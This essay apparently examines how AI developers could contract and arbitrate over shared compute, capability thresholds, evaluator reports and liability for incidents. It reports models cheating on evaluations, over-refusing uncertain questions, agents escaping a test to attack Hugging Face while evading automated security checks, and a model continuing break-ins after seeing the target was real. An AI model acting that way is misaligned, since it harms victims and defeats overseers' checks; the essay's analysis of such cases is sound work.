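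Two developers that jointly paid for a data centre could copy most of this. Every six months, a network engineer would review the logs, work out how much usable computing time each developer had received, and correct any imbalance by changing the next period's allocation. No court would have to act as long as whoever ran the scheduling software followed the engineer's figures. Neither developer should run that software, because it could ignore a finding against itself. Frontier developers have accepted experts on harder questions. In 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an expert panel would verify a claim of artificial general intelligence.

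Computing time is harder to return in kind than oil. Oil keeps its usefulness if it is delivered two years late, but an hour on a two-year-old chip may be worth much less than the hour it replaces, so the contract would have to fix an exchange rate or require payment in money. The expert also can't discover by measurement whose training run should stop when there isn't enough power for both. The amount of oil under A's area is at least a physical quantity, even if nobody can measure it well.

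### When the law makes rivals deal with each other

Redetermination is of no use to a developer that nobody will supply in the first place. American telephone companies faced a version of this problem in the 1990s. The established local companies owned the lines into nearly every home, and a new company could attract few customers if they were unable to call everyone else. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the established companies to connect their rivals, and section 252 set out how to fix the terms:

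1. The new company requests a connection. Both sides must negotiate in good faith, and either can ask the state's utility commission to mediate.
2. Between the 135th and 160th day after the request, either side can petition the commission to arbitrate. The petition must list the open issues and both sides' positions on them.
3. The other company has 25 days to respond. The commission considers only the issues in the petition and the response, and if a company withholds information, it can decide on the best information available.
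4. The commission must resolve every issue within nine months of the original request. It bases connection prices on cost and can include a reasonable profit.
5. The companies write the result into an agreement and submit it to the commission, which has 30 days to approve or reject it. A dissatisfied company can then sue in federal court.

If a state commission fails to act, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) takes its place. Virginia's commission declined to arbitrate under the federal Act, so three rivals of the phone company Verizon petitioned the FCC in 2001. Although the Act sets deadlines, FCC staff did not decide the prices until August 2003.

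The Act calls this arbitration, but it was compulsory for the established company, which did not agree to the procedure or choose the arbitrator and could not avoid a ruling by refusing to negotiate. Nothing comparable obliges SpaceX to rent chips to Anthropic after their agreements end, and a contract cannot impose that duty on a company that never signs it. If governments wanted every developer to have access to compute, they would need to pass a law.

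Developers could still adopt the procedural parts in a private contract: a fixed period for negotiation, a closed list of issues and a deadline for the decision. These would stop B from raising new complaints each time A answered an old one.

### Making the tribunal choose between two prices

When the FCC steps in for a state, its rules normally call for *final-offer arbitration*, in which each side submits one final figure and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Parties who expect an ordinary tribunal to settle between their figures have a reason to exaggerate, but under final-offer rules an exaggerated figure is more likely to lose.

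The two sides still make different offers, and Farber (1980) showed in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* how far apart those offers should be. Suppose a supplier and its customer disagree about the monthly fee for renewing a compute lease. The arbitrator has a fair price in mind and will choose whichever offer is closer to it. Neither side knows that price, but both model it as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of $1.0 billion and a standard deviation σ of $100 million.

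Call the customer's offer *b*, the supplier's higher offer *s*, and the midpoint between them *m*. The customer wins if the arbitrator's fair price is below *m*. Write F(*m*) for the probability of this. The expected fee is then

E = *b* F(*m*) + *s* [1 − F(*m*)].

The supplier chooses *s* to make E as large as possible. Raising *s* brings in more money if the supplier wins, but it also moves the midpoint up and makes winning less likely. At the best offer these two effects cancel out. If *f*(*m*) is the height of the bell curve at the midpoint, this means that

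1 − F(*m*) = ½ (*s* − *b*) *f*(*m*).

The customer wants E to be as small as possible, and the same reasoning gives

F(*m*) = ½ (*s* − *b*) *f*(*m*).

The right-hand sides are identical, so F(*m*) must equal 1 − F(*m*), and each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning. The midpoint is therefore the median, $1.0 billion. Putting F(*m*) = ½ into either equation gives *s* − *b* = 1/*f*(*m*). The height of a normal curve at its centre is 1/(σ√(2π)), so

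*s* − *b* = σ√(2π) ≈ 2.51σ.

With σ at $100 million, the gap is about $251 million. The customer offers about $875 million a month and the supplier asks for about $1,125 million.

Neither side can do better by changing only its own offer. If the supplier asked for $1,200 million, its chance of winning would fall to about 35 per cent and the expected fee from $1,000 million to about $990 million. If it asked for only $1,050 million, it would win about 65 per cent of the time, but the expected fee would be about $988 million.

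The result is also riskier than an ordinary award. An arbitrator free to impose the fair price would typically set a fee about $100 million above or below the median. Under final-offer rules the fee is always $125 million above or below it, and the difference between winning and losing is about $3 billion over a year. Much of the procedure's appeal is that this risk gives both sides a reason to settle first. The risk is worse for a company that cannot afford to lose. Farber found that a party more averse to risk makes a more moderate offer, so it wins more often but gets a worse price on average. A developer that depended on one supplier would probably be the more risk-averse party.

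Real companies would not agree so closely on what the arbitrator was likely to think. In June Anthropic's fee was about $3,850 per chip per month, while Google's contract with SpaceX, at $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, comes to roughly $8,360 per chip. Differences in the chips and services may explain the gap, but each side in a price dispute could cite a credible comparison. Doubling σ to $200 million would double the gap between the offers to about $501 million.

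A 90-day exit would also undermine any ruling on price. If the arbitrator chose $875 million and the supplier could get more elsewhere, the supplier would give notice and be bound by the ruling for only three months. Companies must give up the right to leave for as long as they want an arbitrated price to apply.

### What a compute clause has to define

An adjudicator can apply a rule for shortages much more easily than invent one. When SpaceX still owed Google chips, Cape Fear Advisors noted that SpaceX could build new capacity, miss the deadline, or serve Google from machines already leased to Anthropic. The contract should therefore settle whose work stops first. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, of which A rents 60,000 and the owner uses the rest, and a power failure shuts down 20,000. A keeps 60,000 if customers have priority, 48,000 if both lose the same proportion, and 40,000 if the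 owner has priority. American sales law lets a seller who runs short of goods divide them in any "fair and reasonable" way, and even reserve a share for some of its own needs. A court might borrow that rule for compute, but A would have little idea how many chips it would keep.

The definition of an outage has to cover more than the number of chips with power. Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, Constantin (2026) writes in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had trouble using Colossus 1 for its own models because of delays in the connections to two other sites more than ten miles away, an ageing network and a mixture of chip generations. A customer that used only Colossus 1 might never notice the delays between sites, but one that trained a single model across all three could find many of its chips nearly useless. The contract should state how quickly chips must exchange data,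 and over what period and with which software the parties measure this. The *Shell* case shows why the contract should name the software. The contract should also specify whether planned maintenance and failures of the public grid count as outages.

Security breaches call for action before anyone can hold a hearing. If a customer's AI agents start attacking other companies from rented machines, the machines' owner must be able to cut them off at once. But an owner that competes with the customer could use the same power to interrupt a training run. A workable clause would let the owner isolate only the affected machines and require it to hand over its evidence within a day. A standing expert would then decide within, say, three days whether the isolation should continue. If the expert found no breach, the owner would restore the machines and refund the fees, perhaps from a deposit. The trigger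 could be unauthorised access to a computer outside the contract, which an engineer can check in the logs. This would cover much of what might worry an owner about a customer's AI without requiring anyone to decide what harms humanity.

The compute provider can also commit a breach, because its hardware holds the unreleased models of a customer that is also a rival. Under the filed terms, Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data, but that doesn't settle who may inspect the machines after a suspected theft or how soon the machines' owner must report one.

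For an orderly withdrawal, the parties need to agree on what happens between notice and shutoff. Musk promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", which could mean full service until the last day or a gradual reduction. The customer needs working machines, a fixed price and enough network capacity to copy its data out. It then needs proof that the owner has deleted what remains. SpaceX describes the storage that comes with Anthropic's chips as "exabyte-scale". Copying one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) over a one-terabit-per-second connection would take about 93 days, which is longer than the 90-day notice period.

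## Who decides what an evaluation result means?

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that if OpenAI declared it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the claim. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Verification would have changed the two companies' rights, but the arrangement lasted only about six months.

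A lot of money depended on the panel's answer. According to OpenAI (2025), its revenue-sharing arrangement with Microsoft would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

The panel was the third attempt at this problem. In 2023, VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI* described a simpler arrangement, in which OpenAI's own directors would decide. A more measurable test followed. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report that an undisclosed 2023 agreement set the threshold at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants can count past profits, but judging whether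 a system is able to generate them requires a forecast, and the two companies could have hired forecasters who disagreed.

Little is public about how the panel would have worked. Shortly after the announcement, The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or the definition of AGI. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition had not changed, which left outsiders unable to tell whether the panel would apply the profit test or another standard.

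The companies revised the agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI now shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, according to OpenAI (2026). The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, but Willison took the phrase about progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it had been removed. Two dates and a cap on payments replaced it, and the companies can apply these without an expert's judgement.

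There is no sign that the panel ever considered a claim, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it failed. The Decoder attributes the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach the existing contract. Still, the companies could have kept a capability trigger, and they chose terms that don't depend on one.

### A threshold that moves with the scoring

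Developers that want to slow down together can't replace the trigger with a date so easily, because they care about what the models can do. They could choose a more precise trigger than AGI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it.

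Suppose developers A and B agree that certain safety duties begin once either has a model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. In June 2026 METR reported that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. A developer with this model would have no new duties under the first figure, but the other two would put the model well past the threshold.

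A simplified calculation shows how scoring can have such a large effect. To estimate a horizon, testers run a model on tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to its success rate. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *h* is the horizon, the curve has the form

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *k* log₂(*h*/*t*).

When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is one half, as the definition requires. *k* describes how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *k* = 0.5 and, for simplicity, that all the evidence comes from 100 runs on 40-hour tasks. The model honestly completes 40, honestly fails 30 and cheats on 30, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

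| Treatment of the 30 cheating runs | Success rate on 40-hour tasks | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 of 100, or 40% | 23 hours |
| Leave them out | 40 of 70, or 57% | 60 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70 of 100, or 70% | 130 hours |

A and B could agree on every transcript and still disagree about whether the duties had begun. Each treatment is defensible. Counting a run as a failure when the model cheats seems natural, since it has not done the task. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed, and a model that finds shortcuts its testers overlooked may be more worrying than the lowest figure suggests. The parties should probably use the first row to judge how useful the model is, but using it to judge how dangerous the model could be may lead them to act too late.

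Scoring is only one of the choices that the contract should fix before anyone knows which answer will favour whom.

| Term | How the parties could come to disagree | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | The model may have seen some tasks in training, or the set may contain few tasks as long as 40 hours | A named set with enough tasks on both sides of the threshold, plus a reserve that the evaluator keeps secret |
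| Test harness (the software that gives the model its tools and memory) | The same model may complete many more tasks with better tools | One frozen version, with a procedure for replacing it |
| Elicitation effort (the work testers put into getting the model's best performance) | The model's owner may try a few prompts, while a rival would try for weeks | A minimum budget of staff time, computing and attempts |
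| Scoring | A run may end in a correct answer that the model reached by a forbidden route | A definition of cheating, a rule for counting it, and a named expert to classify doubtful runs |
| Margin of error | The best estimate may be above the threshold while part of the plausible range is below it | A statement of which figure counts |
| Retest | The party that dislikes the result will ask for another | One retest by a different team, with both sets of results pooled |

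Lawyers might give too little attention to the margin of error, which can determine whether a contract's duties begin. Suppose the threshold is 40 hours, the best estimate is 50, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 25 to 110. The duties begin if the contract uses the best estimate, but not if it requires the whole interval to lie above 40. The second rule puts the risk of poor measurement on everyone except the developer under test, and gives that developer a reason to prefer small, noisy tests, which produce wide intervals. Parties that feared a disaster more than a needless delay could instead let the duties begin when the upper end of the interval passed 40.

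Retests are easy to abuse. If a model is over the threshold but each test has a one-in-five chance of putting it under, an owner who could test it five times and submit the best result would have a 67 per cent chance of avoiding the duties (1 − 0.8⁵, if the errors are independent). Pooling all five results removes this advantage.

An evaluator may also reach no conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Scheming research*. If the duty didn't apply without a verdict, a developer could benefit from making its model hard to assess, but if it did, an evaluator could stop a company's work by doing nothing. A contract could send the question to a second evaluator with a short deadline and, if that evaluator also reached no conclusion, require a ruling against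 whichever party had controlled the missing evidence.

With these terms in place, most disputes would be narrow enough for an expert to decide, although a court may give the expert's finding less force than an arbitration award. The parties would still need someone to run the tests, and two developers have already tried running them for each other.

### Developers testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results at the same time in August. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* explains that both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests.

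Anthropic found that, by the standards of its tests, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own models. Yet o4-mini was among the OpenAI models more willing to help with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. On the same evidence, an adjudicator could have to pass o4-mini under a contract that compared overall alignment and fail it under one about misuse.

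OpenAI's tests were also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions when they were uncertain, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. Whether Claude did better depends on how heavily a tester penalises refusals compared with false answers. On tests for scheming (covertly working against the people in charge), Claude models did especially well on some parts and especially badly on others.

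Neither company had much reason to dispute any of this, because no payment or pause depended on it. OpenAI wrote that the areas for improvement Anthropic had found generally matched its own research priorities. A company that stood to lose three months of training might have been less willing to agree.

Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that around the time of the pilot, in August 2025, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly breached its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. Both companies said the ban was unrelated to the evaluation. Still, a developer that supplies access can end the testing by withdrawing it, so a contract with a capability trigger would need to keep the tester's access separate from any other dispute between the companies.

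In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic may have been close to a binding contract to test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on 21 September that the companies and their lawyers had worked on one earlier in the year. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS's summary of the report, each company would have tested the other's commercially available models through an API (the interface through which customers' software uses a model) and would not have kept the other's data. A person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the deal before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment.

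Two later accounts made definite claims that the original report doesn't support. Mint described the companies as still negotiating, while Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that they had killed the deal.

The reported terms would have fitted poorly with a trigger, because testing models already on sale comes too late for a duty that is supposed to begin before release. If the promise not to keep data covered test transcripts, the tester would also have had little to show an adjudicator months later. The companies could have given the transcripts to a neutral custodian. In September, Musk went further and suggested that rival laboratories review each other's models before release. That would improve the timing, but it would also show competitors unreleased products and let them help decide whether those products could be sold.

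### What embedded evaluators may publish

Embedded evaluators avoid some of this conflict because they don't sell competing models. But the developer still controls their access, and in autumn 2026 the companies and evaluators disagreed over who would control the evaluators' reports. In September Amodei had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence".

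Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text, and that it usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

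In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, the evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions, which were independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Their concern is reasonable, because the facts a company most wants to protect are often the ones that show how risky a model is. For instance, a description of the training that taught a model to cheat could help a competitor and also be the main evidence for a finding.

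The developers' concern is reasonable as well. An evaluator that works inside two companies could unintentionally reveal one's methods to the other. But a right to approve the whole report is much broader than protecting trade secrets requires.

A developer can influence a report even without such a right. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, and OpenAI removed nonpublic information from their report. The investigators told Reuters that they also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and that the report lost nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by the findings but admitted that fear of deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in had affected their judgement about what to write and redact.

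On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the most informative on publication, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them:

- OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can check.
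- Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal.

These terms settle part of the dispute fairly sensibly for Apollo. A refusal that Apollo can publish will do OpenAI some harm, so OpenAI has a reason to refuse sparingly. The other assessors have different terms. Transluce, for example, cannot share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

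Evaluators' access to OpenAI remains contested. Altman had promised them "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to its employees. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others, that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine.

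That objection matters more if a rival's duties depend on the result. Reports under OpenAI's present agreements inform the public and OpenAI itself, and a reader who distrusts a redacted report can ignore it. If Developer B had to stop training because of a report on Developer A's model, it would want to see the evidence that A had blacked out. A contract between developers should let the evaluator give the adjudicator the unredacted report in confidence. It should also name someone other than the evaluated developer to decide, within days, whether a disputed passage is a trade secret.

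### One auditor for several developers

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to make evaluation results affect several developers at once. The scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
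4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions. In one, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In another, they agree with each other to pause. In the most demanding, the law requires them to pause. In the fourth, a single organisation, called a *mutual auditor*, evaluates the models of several developers, and those developers have all agreed to pause if any model fails.

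Suppose developers A, B and C hire the same auditor, and A's new model turns out to be capable of planning and carrying out a cyberattack on a power grid. The auditor tells A to stop training that model and tells B and C that a model has failed a particular test. B and C don't need to see A's model or test results, because the auditor can check whether their current projects are likely to produce the same capability. It can also check later whether each of the three has met the conditions for resuming.

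A single auditor applies the same task set, harness and scoring to everyone, which avoids many of the disagreements that separate evaluators would create. Competitors can also act on findings based on each other's confidential information without seeing that information. However, one organisation's mistake can halt every participant. Developer B might accept that developer A's model failed and still argue that its own work is unrelated, or that the auditor is applying the conditions for resuming more strictly to B than to developer C.

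The auditor should not have the final say on complaints about its own work. The developers could let it immediately order a short pause, perhaps two weeks, but require a separate panel to confirm any extension. The panel would check whether the auditor had followed the agreed protocol and order a retest only if it had not.

Two obstacles would arise before any of this. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion in the autumn talks included a rule against evaluators working inside two laboratories at once, which would make a mutual auditor with embedded staff impossible. However, METR has investigated incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies evidently tolerate a shared evaluator for some purposes. The other obstacle is antitrust law, which worried Alaga and Schuett. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also discusses it,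 and *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case that four consumers have brought over an alleged agreement to slow AI.

### How the derivatives market decides what counts as a default

Since 2009, banks and investors have used standing panels to decide whether the event that triggers a contract's payout has occurred. In a *credit default swap*, one side pays a regular premium and the other pays out if a named borrower suffers a *credit event*, such as bankruptcy, a missed payment or certain kinds of debt restructuring. Thousands of contracts can depend on the same borrower. If each pair of traders settled separately whether a restructuring counted, a bank could have to pay out on protection it had sold but fail to collect on identical protection it had bought.

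The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body that publishes the market's standard contracts, solved this by creating Determinations Committees for five regions. A trader submits a question, and if the committee takes it up, the members usually vote within days. Traders agree in their contracts to accept the committee's answer, so a single vote settles the question for all of those contracts.

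A full committee has 15 voting members: ten dealers (mostly large banks) and five investors, such as asset managers and hedge funds. Declaring that a credit event has or has not occurred takes 80 per cent of the votes, or 12 out of 15. If the committee falls short, three outside reviewers hear arguments for both answers and decide. All three must agree to overturn an answer that had more than 60 per cent support in the committee; otherwise two are enough. In 2009 the Americas committee could not reach 80 per cent on whether Cemex, a Mexican cement company, had undergone a restructuring that counted as a credit event, and the reviewers decided that it had.

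The committees' best-known controversy concerned Greece. By the end of February 2012, Greece had proposed that private holders of its bonds give up more than half of their face value, and passed a law letting a majority of holders bind the rest. On 1 March the European committee ruled unanimously that no credit event had yet occurred. Many investors were outraged, because they thought insurance against a Greek default was worthless if it did not cover this. On 9 March, after Greece used the law to force the remaining holders into the exchange, the committee ruled unanimously that a restructuring had occurred. An auction ten days later valued the bonds at 21.5 per cent of face value, so an investor with $10 million of protection received $7.85 million.

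The first ruling closely followed the contract's definition, which required a change that bound all holders of the debt. On 1 March nobody had been bound. But for eight days investors did not know whether Greece could impose the losses in a form that the definition did not cover. Developers could face the same problem if a model was plainly dangerous but scored 38 hours on a test with a 40-hour threshold.

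Critics object most to the members' conflicts of interest. A bank can vote on whether a default occurred while holding contracts that will earn or cost it millions. Defenders reply that the committees publish each member's vote, that the 80 per cent threshold stops a small group from forcing a result, and that traders need members who understand the market. Some firms have also left, which gives the remaining members more influence. ISDA asked the law firm Linklaters to review the system, and the firm's 2024 report recommended adding independent members and publishing more of the reasoning behind decisions. ISDA has since created a separate governance committee to oversee changes to the rules.

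Developers could copy the single binding answer, the short deadline and the outside reviewers, but copying the membership would be riskier. In a swap, one side gains whatever the other loses, so a committee of traders usually includes firms that would benefit from each answer. If six developers agreed to all pause whenever any model crossed a threshold, most of them would lose from a finding that a model had crossed it. An 80 per cent majority would require five of the six votes, so any two members could block the finding and send it to the reviewers. If only the developer whose model crossed the threshold had to pause, the bias would reverse, because its five competitors could gain by voting against it.

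ISDA's committees normally rely on public information, such as a company's announcement that it has missed a payment, so anyone can check whether a ruling fits the facts. But much of the evidence about an unreleased model would be secret, and publishing each member's vote would reveal little about whether it was honest. A committee for AI developers would probably need, from the start, a majority of outsiders with access to the full test record.

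## Who settles the facts and the cost of an incident?

About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which lasted roughly two and a half days. They downloaded source code, and Hugging Face said they had also accessed five customer datasets. No public document shows that the two companies had agreed on who would decide a dispute between them. Each published its own account of the attack. Hugging Face chose not to sue, but by December an advocacy group and the state of California were suing OpenAI.

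### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but whether OpenAI was careless remains in dispute.

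OpenAI's technical report of 26 August contains evidence both for and against the claim that OpenAI was careless. Metz and Stone report for Bloomberg that OpenAI had disabled its usual safeguards for the test, and that one of its teams noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet. OpenAI let the evaluation run, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI conceded in its report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In OpenAI's favour, the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. They also exploited exposed credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, so a court that found OpenAI careless might still reduce what Hugging Face could recover.

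According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), Delangue wanted OpenAI to release complete traces of what the models did, so that outside researchers could study them, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for developers building cybersecurity tools. Neither demand was for compensation in the usual sense. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither as of 27 July.

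OpenAI's technical report and a separate assessment by METR and Redwood Research, published the same day, partly met the first demand. Both describe the traces, but other researchers cannot check the conclusions from a description. Infobae's *Qué es Hugging Face, la empresa que compró Nvidia* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed after the attack to invest $100 million in Hugging Face, and that the talks ended early. The sum matches the second demand, but an investor gets shares in return, so this would not have been the contribution Delangue wanted. There is no public sign that OpenAI has since released the full traces or provided the compute.

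Nvidia then agreed to buy Hugging Face, and Asianet Newsable's *The OpenAI Agent Breach That Led To Nvidia's $13B Hugging Face Deal* gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. Federal anti-hacking law generally allows a victim two years to sue, so Hugging Face could still decide to sue OpenAI. But as its owner, Nvidia would have little reason to pursue a case, because it sells chips to OpenAI and has invested $30 billion in it.

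Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, did sue OpenAI. It filed its complaint on 29 September under California's Unfair Competition Law, asking for an injunction but no damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Politico that once Hugging Face had indicated it would not go to court, he decided it was important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

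LASST says it has standing (a sufficient stake in the matter to bring a case) because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling gives this argument some support. The court allowed a medical association to sue an insurer under the same law because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's practices.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of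 $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, but it could instead count each person misled.

OpenAI called LASST's case "completely without merit". It told the Associated Press that California appeared to be singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Neither case appears to have produced a ruling by December 2026.

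### What happened, who was at fault and what must change

These are separate questions, and one forum seldom suits all three.

Engineers with access to both companies' logs are best placed to establish what happened, but OpenAI and Hugging Face did not jointly appoint anyone to do this. OpenAI chose its own advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and invited METR and Redwood to assess how the models had behaved. Hugging Face wrote its own technical account. The public had to reconcile the accounts. For example, OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI may have meant only its own customers, and a joint report would have made that clear.

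The facts do not settle who was at fault. METR and Redwood found that the agents tried to evade automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into hiding from people, which helps explain how the attack went on for days. Whether OpenAI should have had more people watching is a legal question about what a careful developer would have done, and only a court, or a tribunal that both sides had accepted, could give a binding answer.

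A California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI can still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, or that Hugging Face contributed to it. Developers that arbitrated under another law might not have this rule, and would need to write it into their contract if they wanted it.

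Deciding what must change is partly an engineering question, and judges may struggle with it. LASST wants an order that stops OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without permission. OpenAI could say it has never done this knowingly. LASST argues that wilful blindness is enough, but a court would have to decide how many warnings a company may miss before it counts as wilfully blind. A requirement to disconnect a test from the internet, and to have an outsider verify this every month, would be much easier to enforce. The companies' engineers could write such a requirement better than a judge could, but an agreement between two companies would not protect the next victim.

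### When an outside evaluator shares the fault

Developers often hire other companies to test their models, so the victim of an incident may have two companies to blame. Irregular, an Israeli security firm, builds imitation networks for models to attack. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests that Irregular oversaw. The test environments had been connected to the internet by mistake, so the agents, unlike those in the Hugging Face attack, did not have to escape.

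Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, accepted much of the blame. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he said that his firm had not set up the isolation controls as intended, and that the cause was a configuration problem, not models subverting safeguards. According to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Anthropic had earlier called the problem a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that left machines running Claude online while the models were told they had no access. The two companies may not be equally responsible for that misunderstanding, so an adjudicator would want to see which of them had promised to check the connection.

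The models' behaviour is evidence against the developer. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, summarises Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents. In the first, the imaginary target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real one in four runs. In all four, the model eventually met evidence that the system was real but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must still be part of the test. A victim could fairly argue that Irregular made the break-ins possible and that Anthropic built a model that did not stop when it should have.

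Suppose developer A hires evaluator E, and A's model causes $10 million of economic loss to a company, V, during a test. A court finds E 70 per cent at fault and A 30 per cent. In California, each wrongdoer is generally liable for all of a victim's economic loss, so V can collect the full $10 million from A. A must then recover $7 million from E. If their contract limits E's liability to $1 million, A pays $9 million, three times its $3 million share. Even without a limit, E may not have the money. The evaluator Irregular, for example, raised $80 million in one funding round, which a few serious incidents could exhaust.

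A and E have a contract, so they can easily agree to arbitrate how to divide the cost. V has not signed it and can go to court. The arbitrators could put A's share at 30 per cent and the court could later put it at 60, because neither has to follow the other's decision. A and E could reduce this risk by agreeing that the arbitrators will wait for any court judgment on V's claim and adopt its findings.

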